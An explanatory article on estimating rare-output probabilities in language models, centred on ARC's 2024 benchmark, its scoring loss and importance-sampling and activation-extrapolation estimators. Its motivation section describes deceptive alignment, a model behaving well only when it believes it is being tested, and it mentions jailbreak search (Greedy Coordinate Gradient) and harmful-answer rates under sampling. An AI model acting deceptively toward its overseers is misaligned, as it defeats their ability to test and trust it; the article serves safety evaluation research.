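# Benchmarks for estimating how likely language models are to produce rare outputs, and how simple methods fare on them

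## What does it mean to estimate the probability of an output too rare to observe?

Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how likely a machine-learning model is to produce a defined output so rare that running the model on random inputs would almost never show it. Other fields have long faced similar problems. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of accident rates in commercial aircraft and the frequency of faults in high-volume manufacturing. Later work on language models mostly starts from the formulation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), a paper from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC).

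The aim is to estimate how likely a rare output is, whereas red teaming searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding one such input does not show how often the failure occurs. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know the frequency, because almost any failure is possible in principle.

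### The formal problem

The definition needs an input distribution D, meaning a formally specified source that supplies the model's inputs; a model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x); and a yes-or-no property C of outputs, with C = 1 when the output has the property. The quantity to estimate is

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn at random from D.

Here p is the true probability of the target event, C(M(x)) = 1, and p-hat is a method's estimate of p. An input on which the event occurs is a positive example.

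C can be simple or very elaborate. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 theory post from the Alignment Research Center, the model is an engineering assistant and C is a detector that flags any suggested action that would cause large-scale harm. Wu and Hilton show that C can even represent a loose notion like "writes buggy code". A second language model is given the first model's output and asked whether the code has bugs, and C is 1 if the reply ends in yes. The estimate is then the probability that the second model says the code has bugs, whether or not it does.

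A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The small models that Wu and Hilton tested have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a decoding rule uses these scores to choose the next token. Argmax decoding, also called greedy decoding, always chooses the token with the highest logit, so the same input always gives the same output.

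The usual alternative is to pick the next token at random, with probabilities set by the logits. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called the temperature. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 5, 3 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. At temperature 0.5 they are about 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.0045%, so the least likely token goes from about one draw in 170 to one in 22,000. As T falls towards zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, which is why people also call argmax decoding "temperature 0". After each draw, the chosen token is added to the text and the model runs again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

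### Why counting fails

The obvious method is naive sampling, which runs the model on n random inputs and divides the number of times the output appears by n. It works well while the output's true probability p is comfortably above 1/n. Wu and Hilton allowed each method they compared 2¹⁶ = 65,536 runs of the model, so naive sampling is unreliable in their comparison when p is close to or below 1/65,536.

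| True probability p | Expected hits in 65,536 samples | Chance of at least one hit | Expected occurrences in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 | 48% | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0066 | 0.65% | 100 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000066 | 0.0066% | 1 |

At p = 10⁻⁷, more than 99% of tests with 65,536 samples produce no hits and return an estimate of exactly zero. A test with one hit returns 1/65,536, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is some 150 times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true probability over endless repetitions, but no single test gives an estimate near it. As Wu and Hilton note, the sample mean also cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, since the estimate is almost always zero in both cases.

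A test with no hits still gives an upper bound on the output's probability, p. The chance of no hits in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. A tester who sees no hits can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. With 65,536 samples, the bound is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. But the result is also compatible with much lower rates. Over a billion queries, a rate at the bound would mean about 46,000 occurrences, a rate of 10⁻⁷ would mean about 100, and a rate of 10⁻¹² would most likely mean none.

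Taking more samples helps, but slowly. To claim with 95% confidence that a billion queries will produce less than one expected occurrence, a tester needs about three billion samples without a hit. Estimating a probability takes more samples than bounding it. With n samples and an output of probability p, the relative error of naive sampling is about 1/√(np), so estimating p = 10⁻⁷ to within about 10% takes a hundred hits, or about a billion samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives a looser rule, on the order of a million samples for an event with probability 10⁻⁵. That yields about ten hits and an error of about a third, which is often good enough for finding the order of magnitude. These figures all assume that the test samples come from the same source as the real queries.

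### Where the randomness comes from

Wu and Hilton use argmax decoding, so the input determines the output, and the only randomness is in which input is drawn. Parulekar and Liu (2026) use the same setup in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Most other recent work fixes the input and randomizes the output instead. Yang and colleagues, for example, estimate how often the model produces the target event from a given input when it samples its response token by token. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, combine both sources of randomness. They draw queries at random, and each query has its own probability, called its elicitation probability, of producing the behaviour when the model samples a response.

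Formally, the difference is slight. Asked about it during a talk at a FAR.AI event, Jacob Hilton said that one can imagine some random bits alongside D (Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*). If the input includes the random numbers used to choose each later token, the output is again a fixed function of the input and the definition above applies unchanged.

For testing, though, it matters whether the chance comes from the choice of query or from the model's sampling. If p is 10⁻⁶ overall, one query in a million might fail every time, or every query might fail one time in a million. A tester learns nothing from re-running the same thousand queries in the first case, but in the second, re-running them is as good as collecting new ones. In the first case, an attacker who finds a failing query can also use it to cause the failure every time.

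Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a test can miss when it takes one greedy response per query, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests, without using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

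Some of that rise could come from errors by the automatic classifier that labeled answers as harmful. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself produce a hit on about 63% of requests. The lower figure for Olmo suggests that the error rate is well below that, at least on Olmo's answers, so most of Llama's 74% is probably real. Classifier errors become a bigger problem as the target event gets rarer, because false positives have to be even rarer than the event.

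### Why such rare events matter

The simplest reason to estimate such probabilities is that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets hold only hundreds to thousands, as Jones and colleagues observe. Liu and colleagues cite a reported figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ per message would occur about 2,500 times a day. Safety training does not solve this problem, because it makes bad outputs less likely and so, as Dorman and colleagues put it, pushes them towards the tails of the output distribution, where developers no longer see them.

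The expected number of harmful outputs is close to the probability of at least one only when that number is far below one. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a 10⁻⁶ chance of harm, and correctly calculate an average of one harmful output a day. But their footnote also equates that average with the chance of at least one, which is about 63%. A developer might tolerate some number of ordinary bad answers per day, but the Alignment Research Center defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur in the real world. It classes destroying all life on Earth as catastrophic and a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable. For a catastrophe, the expected count over the whole life of the deployment has to be far below one, which requires a per-query probability p too small to estimate by counting.

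Hilton instead gave distribution shift as the main reason, meaning that inputs in deployment differ from those used in testing. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ under the test distribution can become common when the inputs change, either because users search for inputs that trigger it or because the model learned a goal that fits its training data but not the new inputs. Jones and colleagues deliberately excluded shift by assuming that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so their forecasts account only for the number of queries.

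A listener at Hilton's talk asked why a probability measured on the old inputs should be informative if the worry is that the inputs will change. Hilton replied that adversarial training, in which developers find bad inputs and train the model on them, faces the same difficulty, because somebody has to come up with plausible situations. Estimation requires less, though, because the tester only has to describe a distribution that includes the dangerous situation. For example, if a forged newspaper from the future is unconvincing because it names the wrong president, the tester can randomise the name and other doubtful details, and some small fraction of the forgeries may be right. Hilton was unsure how good an answer this was, and it does seem partial, because the tester must still guess a family of inputs that includes the dangerous one. ARC acknowledges this difficulty in its theory post.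 Adding noise to the training inputs widens the distribution, and in the limit a uniform distribution over all inputs is certain to contain any catastrophic ones, but these may look nothing like the inputs the model will receive in use.

The third motivation is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in deployment and behaves well only in training. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* treats this as a special case of distribution shift, and it drives much of ARC's interest. ARC argues that such a model, however good it is at recognising tests, will occasionally mistake a test for deployment and act badly. Those mistakes may be far too rare to observe, but a benign model would act catastrophically much more rarely still, because catastrophic actions are complicated and unlikely to happen by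 chance. The gap between the two probabilities should be wide enough for a rough estimate to reveal it.

The plan works only if the input distribution assigns some probability, however small, to situations that would make the model misbehave, and if C is strict enough that a benign model does not trigger it by accident. ARC accepts that the plan fails if the model misbehaves only on a particular input that the testers neither know about nor can produce.

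### What "the tail" refers to

Writers on this subject use "the tail" to mean different things. Often they mean only that the event is rare under the distribution being tested, meaning that p is small for the given D, M and C. The "tail risks" that Angell and colleagues estimate are mostly of this kind. They are harmful responses with probabilities around 10⁻⁴, which ordinary sampling turns up given 10,000 tries.

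An event that is rare in testing can become more common later. Parulekar and Liu remark that the rarity of a failure is often relative. A jailbreak might account for one query in a billion until someone posts it on a forum, and one in a hundred thousand afterward, even though the model has not changed. The relevant probability is then the one under the new query distribution, which may be much larger than p under the old one.

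ARC's theory post instead considers catastrophic inputs so rare that nobody can find even one with a feasible amount of computation, whether by random sampling or deliberate search. This worst-case sense of the tail depends on how hard an input is to find as well as how rare it is. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code that is quick to compute and infeasible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that yields a given code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating it as random. An input that produces an output with p = 10⁻⁹, on the other hand, may be quite easy to find by adjusting the input step by step to raise the output's logit. Whether someone can find such an input depends on the model, the search method and the available computation, not on p alone.

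## How does ARC's 2024 benchmark set and score its tasks?

Each task in Wu and Hilton's benchmark combines a small language model, a source of random inputs and one token from the model's vocabulary. The task is to estimate how often the model would output that token next. Wu and Hilton measured the correct answer to within sampling error by running each model on more than four billion inputs from each source. They allow the estimators only a tiny fraction of that computation.

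### The models and the target event

The three models are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They have one, two and four layers, come from TransformerLens, a software library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, and were trained on web text and code. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, an undergraduate thesis with a chapter based on the ARC paper, Wu (2025) explains how such a model computes its output. The model first turns each input token into a vector of 512 numbers. Each layer then updates these vectors, first moving information between token positions and then processing each position on its own. Finally, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix to get the 48,262 logits.

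Decoding is by argmax, so the target event occurs when the target token t has the highest logit. If Mᵢ(x) is the logit of token i on input x, the quantity to estimate is

p = Pr[Mₜ(x) > Mᵢ(x) for every i ≠ t], for x drawn at random from D.

Only the token the model scores highest counts as its output, even if another token scores almost as high. Apart from ties, each input has exactly one output token, so for a given model and input distribution the probabilities of all 48,262 tokens add up to 1. The benchmark's targets are tokens that almost never score highest.

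### Eight input distributions

Wu and Hilton define each input distribution by choosing a length and giving each position its own distribution over tokens. They draw each token independently. Some positions always hold the same token because their distribution gives it all the probability. Wu's thesis lists the eight distributions with their lengths.

| Name | Tokens | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
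| hex | 33 | Hexadecimal characters | Development |
| camel | 33 | Capitalized words and word pieces, at their frequency in Python code | Development |
| colon | 34 | Python tokens, always ending with a colon | Development |
| if | 34 | Python tokens, always starting with "if" | Development |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capital letters and punctuation | Test |
| english | 26 | English words, word pieces and punctuation | Test |
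| spanish | 25 | Spanish words and word pieces | Test |
| icl | 29 | A repeating pattern of letters and matching words | Test |

The hex inputs contain only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, and one begins aa5acbf6aad46881. Because a token can cover more than one character, Wu and Hilton weight the tokens by how often they occur in long random hexadecimal strings. A target for this distribution might be a token that the model ranks as the most likely next token for one such string in ten million. The target doesn't have to be harmful or interesting, because the task is only to estimate how often the model ranks it first.

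The name icl stands for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. Each input spells out ARCTHEORY, with each letter followed by "for" and a random word that starts with that letter. One example begins "A for American R for Return C for crack". The input then ends with a random letter and "for", and the model has to continue. In this example the last letter is V, so a model that has picked up the pattern should continue with a word beginning with V. Only ten of the 29 positions vary, the nine words and the last letter. For the model to output an unusual word beginning with V, the last letter probably has to be V, which happens in one input out of 26, and the nine earlier words may also have to be an unusual combination.

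Drawing tokens independently makes the inputs unnatural. The english distribution has realistic word frequencies but no grammar, and one of its examples includes the words "from cm an in one to shooting everyone". Independence lets Wu and Hilton calculate the exact probability of any input by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Importance sampling needs this probability to reweight its samples. One of their two importance sampling methods also uses independence in its definition, while for the other it is convenient but not required. Their activation extrapolation methods do not need independence.

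Wu and Hilton developed their methods using only the first four distributions, then ran the finished methods on the other four, so that they could not tailor the designs to the test inputs. According to Wu, the results were qualitatively the same on both halves. Both halves use the same three models, so the split checks whether a method carries over to new kinds of input but not to new models.

### Reference probabilities and their noise

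Wu and Hilton established the ground truth by naive sampling on a much larger scale. For each model and distribution, they ran the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and recorded which token it ranked highest. A single run covers the whole vocabulary, because every input adds one to some token's count. Three models and eight distributions make 24 runs, or about 103 billion inputs in total. This was feasible because the models are small and the inputs are short.

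Wu and Hilton then picked 256 tokens at random from each run, among those with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Some runs evidently had fewer than 256 eligible tokens, because when Parulekar and Liu reused the benchmark, they had the full 2,048 targets for the one-layer model but 1,951 for the two-layer model and 1,927 for the four-layer one.

At the bottom of this range, the reference values are rough. A token with a true probability of 10⁻⁹ should win about 4.29 times in 2³² inputs, so the relative standard error is about 48%. Parulekar and Liu calculate that this error falls to 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 4.8% at 10⁻⁷. The noise affects many of the tasks, since about 22% of their targets won fewer than 20 times.

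The cutoff at 10⁻⁹ also biases the rarest reference values upward. Hits come in whole numbers, so a token needs at least five to qualify. A token whose true probability is exactly 10⁻⁹ has about a 43% chance of getting that many. One with half that probability still has about a 7% chance, and if it qualifies, its reference value is more than twice the true one. An estimator that gave the correct probability for such a token would appear to underestimate it. The bias quickly disappears for more common tokens, but because of it, small differences between methods on the rarest targets are not very informative.

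### Why each method gets 65,536 model calls

Each method gets a budget of 2¹⁶ model calls, one 65,536th of what the ground truth took. Wu says the budget had to be too small for naive sampling to work on these targets but large enough for one of ARC's own methods, which recombines the internal activations from n inputs into n² artificial ones. With n = 2¹⁶ this gives 2³² combinations, in theory enough to detect a probability of 10⁻⁹, so the method has a fair chance over the whole range.

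Wu's claim that naive sampling would almost never produce a positive estimate in this range holds for most of the targets, but not for those near 10⁻⁵. If the targets were spread evenly across the four orders of magnitude, naive sampling would produce a positive estimate for about 6% of them. Parulekar and Liu's counts suggest that the real spread is fairly even, with somewhat more targets at the rare end.

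### What the Itakura–Saito loss rewards

To score an estimate, Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss,

L = p/p-hat − ln(p/p-hat) − 1,

where p is the reference probability and p-hat the estimate. Lower is better. If r stands for the ratio p/p-hat, the loss is r − ln r − 1 and its slope is 1 − 1/r. The slope is negative when r is below 1 and positive when r is above 1, so the loss has a single minimum of zero at r = 1, where the estimate is exactly right.

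An estimate that is too low by a factor of k gives r = k and a loss of k − ln k − 1. An estimate that is too high by the same factor gives r = 1/k and a loss of 1/k + ln k − 1. For large errors, the loss grows in proportion to k when the estimate is too low, but only in proportion to ln k when it is too high.

| Size of error | Cost if too low | Cost if too high |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
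| Factor of 10 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| Factor of 100 | 94.4 | 3.62 |
| Factor of 1,000 | 992 | 5.91 |

An estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. A few severe underestimates can also determine a method's average score, even if none of them is zero. If a method gets the probabilities of 255 out of 256 tokens exactly right and underestimates the last one by a factor of 1,000, its average loss is 3.9, which is worse than if it had overestimated every token by a factor of 100.

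The Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio of p to p-hat, so a tenfold overestimate gives the same loss anywhere in the range. Ordinary squared error, (p − p-hat)², would not work here because it depends on the absolute size of the error. If one estimate is 10% too high for a token with p = 10⁻⁵ and another is ten times the true value for a token with p = 10⁻⁹, the squared errors are 10⁻¹² and 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the first error counts over 12,000 times as much as the second. The most common targets would determine the result, and a method that always estimated zero would have a tiny loss.

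Squared error in the logarithm of the probability would also treat all parts of the range alike, but it is not a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which an uncertain forecaster does best by reporting the probability they actually expect. Suppose a forecaster thinks that p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The expected value is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is also the right number for predicting how many failures will occur on average. Squared error in the logarithm is lowest at 10⁻⁷, which is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale and 50 times too low for that prediction. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the expected loss for answering p-hat is E[p]/p-hat + ln(p-hat) plus a constant, where E[p] is the expected value of p. This is lowest when p-hat = E[p]. In the example, the expected loss is about 3.9 for an answer of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 49 for an answer of 10⁻⁷.

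Wu chose the loss because it is proper and sensitive to small probabilities. It also penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. He does not mention this, but it suits a safety test, where an underestimate can hide a real danger. A footnote in the Alignment Research Center's online summary of the paper swaps the estimated and true probabilities. As written, it would give a tenfold overestimate a loss of 6.70 and a tenfold underestimate a loss of 1.40, and the loss function would no longer be proper.

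### The fitted correction and the constant guess

The methods often do return zero, so without some adjustment many of their scores would be infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore replace each raw estimate x with

a·xᶜ + b

and score the result. They choose a, b and c to make the loss as small as possible. On a logarithmic scale, a shifts all the estimates up or down and c stretches or compresses them. The constant b sets a floor. For example, suppose that a = 0.1, c = 0.9 and b = 10⁻⁸. A raw estimate of 10⁻⁶ becomes about 4.1 × 10⁻⁷, while a raw estimate of zero becomes 10⁻⁸ and has a finite cost.

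Wu and Hilton fit each method separately for each distribution. The simplest of ARC's methods, which treats a difference between logits as normally distributed, has its own formula with fitted constants. To avoid overfitting, they use leave-one-out cross-validation. They set one token aside, fit the constants to the remaining tokens, score the token they set aside, and repeat this for every token. The fit still needs the other tokens' reference probabilities, even on the four test distributions, and Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have these in a real deployment.

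If a method returns zero for every token, the correction's fit turns all its estimates into the same number, b, so Wu and Hilton score naive sampling by the loss of the best possible constant guess. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the best constant is the average of the true probabilities. For targets spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, this average is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and guessing it gives an average loss of about 2.4.

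Substituting a constant guess for naive sampling slightly understates how well sampling would do, because sampling would hit a few of the most common targets and give some information about them. But the constant guess relies on the typical target probability, which a real tester who had seen no hits would not know. The constant guess is still easy to beat, and Wu calls the baselines that his activation-based method outperformed "quite weak".

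The noise in the reference values is modest compared with a loss of 2.4. An estimator that returned the true probabilities would still have a loss of about 0.1 per token at 10⁻⁹ and about 0.01 at 10⁻⁸. Parulekar and Liu reach a similar conclusion by measuring the spread of errors in powers of ten. The noise has a standard deviation of at most about 0.19, or a factor of 1.5. The errors of the two estimators they studied most closely varied from token to token by 0.6 to 3.1, or a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. The noise is therefore too small to explain the methods' large errors, but it can matter when two methods score almost the same on the rarest tokens.

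### Limits that ARC acknowledges

One of the two main limits ARC names in the setup is that the input tokens are independent of one another, unlike those in human writing. Wu suggests producing the inputs with a separate generative model, which would give them grammar and context. The activation extrapolation methods would work on such inputs unchanged, but the importance sampling methods would need adapting.

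The other is that the target event is a single token. A developer worried about one token could block it with a filter, which would make its probability exactly zero, with no need for an estimate. The behaviours that concern ARC probably involve long stretches of generated text or interaction with the outside world, such as forming a plan and carrying it out. These behaviours depend on many tokens in sequence, and no simple filter can recognize them.

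Parulekar and Liu add model size to the list. All their own evidence comes from the same one- to four-layer transformers, and they say nobody has tested whether their method's pattern of errors persists at modern scale. Repeating the benchmark on a large model would also take much more computation, since finding the ground truth takes another 4.3 billion runs for each pairing of a model with an input distribution.

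## How do the competing estimators work?

In 65,536 runs on ordinary inputs, the model would never output most of the benchmark's target tokens, so a useful estimator needs another source of information. Wu and Hilton tried two approaches. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target token common, then reweights the results. Activation extrapolation draws ordinary inputs, records the model's internal numbers (its activations) and calculates how often such numbers would produce the target.

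### Importance sampling

Write D(x) for the probability of input x under the input distribution D. The true probability p is the sum of D(x) over all positive examples. Now take a second distribution q, called the proposal distribution, and multiply and divide each term by q(x):

p = Σ D(x) = Σ q(x) · [D(x)/q(x)], summed over the positive examples.

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q, in which each positive example counts as D(x)/q(x) and every other input counts as zero. A tester can therefore draw n inputs from q, add up the weights D(x)/q(x) of the positive examples, and divide by n. This gives an unbiased estimate of p if q gives some probability to every positive example that D can produce.

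Suppose an input has four tokens, each drawn from 100 equally likely ones, and the target event occurs only if all four are one particular token, A. Then p = (1/100)⁴ = 10⁻⁸, and naive sampling would need about ten billion inputs to estimate it to within 10%. Suppose the proposal q instead gives A a probability of 1/2 at each position and splits the rest evenly among the other 99 tokens. An input drawn from q is AAAA with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. Its weight is (0.01/0.5)⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, because A has a probability of 0.01 at each position under D and 0.5 under q. The average is 1/16 × 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸, which equals p, and about 1,500 samples are enough to estimate it to within 10%.

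A proposal that always produced AAAA would do even better in this example. Every sample would be a hit with a weight of 10⁻⁸, so a single sample would give p exactly. In general, the best possible proposal draws only positive examples, in proportion to their original probabilities, and every weight then equals p. Building this proposal requires already knowing which inputs are positive examples and their total probability, so practical methods can only approximate it.

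Concentrating the proposal on too few of the positive examples is risky. Suppose the event also occurs when a different token, B, fills all four positions, so that p = 2 × 10⁻⁸, but the tester keeps the proposal built around A. The input BBBB then comes up about 6.5 times in ten billion samples. A test with 65,536 samples will almost certainly miss it and return about 10⁻⁸, half the true value, with thousands of hits and no sign that anything is wrong. In the very rare test that includes BBBB, that one sample has a weight of about 15 and pushes the estimate to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than 10,000 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, but as with naive sampling, that doesn't make the estimate from a single test reliable.

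In his talk, Hilton said the proposal distribution should make positive examples much more common while staying representative of them, or a few enormous weights will dominate the result. He contrasted this with adversarial training, which may be concerned with a specific adversary who finds bad inputs in one particular way, whereas an estimator has to cover all the ways the event can happen.

### Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling

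In the example, the tester knew which token to favour. With a real model, the estimator has to find which tokens to favour, and ARC's simpler method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), uses gradients to do this.

The model receives each input token as a row of 48,262 numbers, with a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 for every other token. Real inputs contain only zeros and ones, but the model's calculations also work for values in between. The gradient measures how fast the target token's logit rises as each of these numbers increases. Apart from a constant, the gradient approximates how much the logit would change if a different token took that position. One backward pass gives the gradient for every possible token at every position, about 1.6 million numbers for a 33-token input.

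ITGIS averages these gradients over many inputs to give each token a score at each position. It then sets the proposal's probability for token v at position i as

qᵢ(v) ∝ Dᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T),

where Dᵢ(v) is the token's original probability, sᵢ(v) is its score and T is a temperature that controls how strongly the scores count. The symbol ∝ means that the method then rescales the probabilities at each position so that they add up to 1. This T is unrelated to the temperature at which the model produces its output, which remains zero. Because the formula multiplies the original probability, a token that never appears at some position under D never appears there under q either.

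Suppose that each A in the four-token example raises the target's logit by 3, that no other token affects it, and that the target has the highest logit only when all four tokens are A. A then scores 3 at each position and every other token scores zero. At T = 0.65, the exponential multiplies A's weight by about 100, so its probability rises from 1% to about 50%, which gives the proposal in the example. At T = 3, A's probability rises only to 2.7%, and the event occurs about once in two million samples. At T = 0.3, the event occurs in nearly every sample.

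Lower temperatures thus produce more hits, but from a narrower range of inputs. Wu notes that this form of q maximizes the average score minus T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much q differs from D.

The definition is circular, because a token's score is its average gradient over inputs drawn from q, and q depends on the scores. ITGIS deals with this by repeated refinement:

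1. Set all scores to zero, so that q is the same as D.
2. Draw a batch of inputs from q, and calculate an importance sampling estimate from the positive examples in it.
3. Average the gradients over the batch and use them to update the scores.
4. Calculate the new q, and repeat from step 2.

The scores are moving averages over all the batches so far, with each batch counting 0.9 times as much as the one after it. Averaging reduces the noise from individual batches. Older gradients get less weight because they come from ordinary inputs, where a token's effect may differ from its effect when the model is close to outputting the target.

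The final answer is the average of the estimates from all the batches. Each batch's q is fixed before its inputs are drawn, so each estimate is unbiased, and so is the average. The early batches will usually contain no positive examples and contribute zeros, but this matters little if most of the later batches contain some. If the first tenth of the batches contain none, the average is about 10% too low, which is a small error when the targets span four powers of ten.

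A more serious weakness of ITGIS is that it gives each position its own distribution and ignores combinations of tokens. Wu's example is a model whose target logit is high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. No token is better than any other in either position, because only the match matters. A proposal with independent positions can make matches common only by concentrating on one or two tokens. For half of its inputs to end in a matching pair, some token must have at least half of the probability in both positions. The proposal then mostly produces matches of the favoured token and rarely produces the others, just as the proposal built around A missed B.

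### Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling

ARC's second method scores the whole input at once. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) uses the proposal

q(x) ∝ D(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T),

where Mₜ(x) is the logit that the model actually gives the target token on input x. Inputs that end in a matching pair get a high probability under this q whichever token they repeat.

The difficulty is how to draw samples from it. The positions are no longer independent, so the method cannot draw the tokens separately. It also cannot calculate q(x) directly, because the rescaling constant is a sum over every possible input. MHIS therefore uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling with a random walk. The walk starts from an input drawn from D and changes at most one token per step:

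1. Pick a position at random.
2. Calculate the gradient of the target's logit at that position.
3. Draw a replacement token v with probability proportional to Dᵢ(v) · exp(gᵥ/T), where gᵥ is the gradient for that token.
4. Run the model on the changed input, and either accept the change or keep the old input.

Wu and Hilton adapted their method for choosing replacements from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that uses gradients to find jailbreak prompts. According to Wu, any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method in a similar way, as long as the weights can be calculated.

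The acceptance step corrects for errors in the gradient, which is only an approximation. If φ(x′|x) is the chance of suggesting the new input x′ from the old input x, the method calculates

r = [q(x′) · φ(x|x′)] / [q(x) · φ(x′|x)]

and accepts the change with probability r, or always if r is above 1. The unknown constant cancels because q appears on both the top and the bottom. Suppose that T = 1, that the old and new tokens are equally likely under D, and that the change raises the target's logit from 3 to 5. The new input is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely under q. If the method suggests this change 20% of the time and the reverse change 5% of the time, r is 7.4 × 0.05/0.20, or about 1.85, and the method accepts. It would accept the reverse change about 54% of the time. In the long run, these rules make the walk visit each input in proportion to q(x).

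The starting input is typical of D and may be very unlikely under q, so the method discards the samples from an initial burn-in period. The later samples are still not independent, because each input differs from the one before it by at most one token. The walk can also get stuck around one group of positive examples. To get from one matching pair to another by changing one token at a time, it must pass through an input whose last two tokens don't match, and the method will usually reject that step because the input has a low target logit. A stuck walk misses the other groups of positive examples, just as a proposal that is too narrow does.

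To weight the samples, MHIS still needs the rescaling constant that cancelled in the acceptance step. Call it Z, so that q(x) = D(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T)/Z. Multiplying both sides by exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) leaves D(x)/Z on the right, and since the values of D(x) add up to 1, the average of exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) over inputs drawn from q is exactly 1/Z. The walk's own samples provide an estimate of this average, so the method needs no further runs of the model. The weight of a sample is Z · exp(−Mₜ(x)/T), and substituting the estimate of Z gives a simple formula:

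p-hat = [sum of exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) over the positive samples] / [sum of exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) over all samples].

The estimate is the share of positive examples among the samples, weighted so that samples with higher target logits count less. The denominator depends heavily on inputs with a low target logit, which are common under D, but the walk mostly visits other inputs. If it misses them, the denominator is too small and the estimate too high. Wu reports that how Z is estimated makes little difference in practice, because most of the error comes from other steps. The last line of the pseudocode in his thesis inverts the weight, but the formula in the text is correct.

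### How strong a competitor importance sampling was

ARC is mainly interested in methods that use a model's internals, but Hilton said in his talk that the team also put a lot of effort into getting good black-box methods, such as importance sampling, to work. These could be useful in practice even if they fail in the worst case. The two importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, both search for promising inputs, and MHIS's search is taken from a successful jailbreaking algorithm.

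ITGIS and MHIS are probably not the best that importance sampling can do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls them relatively simple compared with other sampling methods, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, which builds many candidate texts token by token and keeps those that look most likely to lead to the target. ARC says such methods might have done better, but it did not implement them because it was more excited about activation extrapolation. The benchmark therefore gives a lower bound on how well importance sampling can do with this budget.

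Both methods return zero when they find no positive examples, which Parulekar and Liu often observed for the rarest targets.

### The Gaussian baseline

Activation extrapolation can give a positive estimate even if the target token doesn't have the highest logit on any sampled input. Wu and Hilton call it non-constructive because it can estimate an event's probability without finding an input that produces the event.

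The simplest version is the Gaussian logit difference. For each sampled input, it subtracts the highest logit of any token from the target token's logit. The difference is zero if the target token has the highest logit and negative otherwise. The method calculates the mean and standard deviation of these differences, assumes they follow a normal distribution, and uses the share of that distribution above zero as its probability estimate. If the mean is −12 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is six standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is about 10⁻⁹.

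Such estimates are very sensitive to the width of the curve. If the standard deviation were 2.2 instead of 2, the estimate would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or 25 times higher. They also depend on the curve's shape. Most samples come from the middle of the distribution, so a bell curve can fit them well and still be badly wrong six standard deviations out.

In the benchmark, Wu and Hilton use a more flexible formula,

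p-hat = exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

with a, b, c and ε fitted across the targets. The exponential has the shape of the bell curve's height, which far from the mean is nearly proportional to the area beyond that point. The fitted constants can correct the curve's width and overall level if the same correction works for most of the targets. They cannot help when two targets have the same μ and σ but different tails, since the formula gives both the same estimate.

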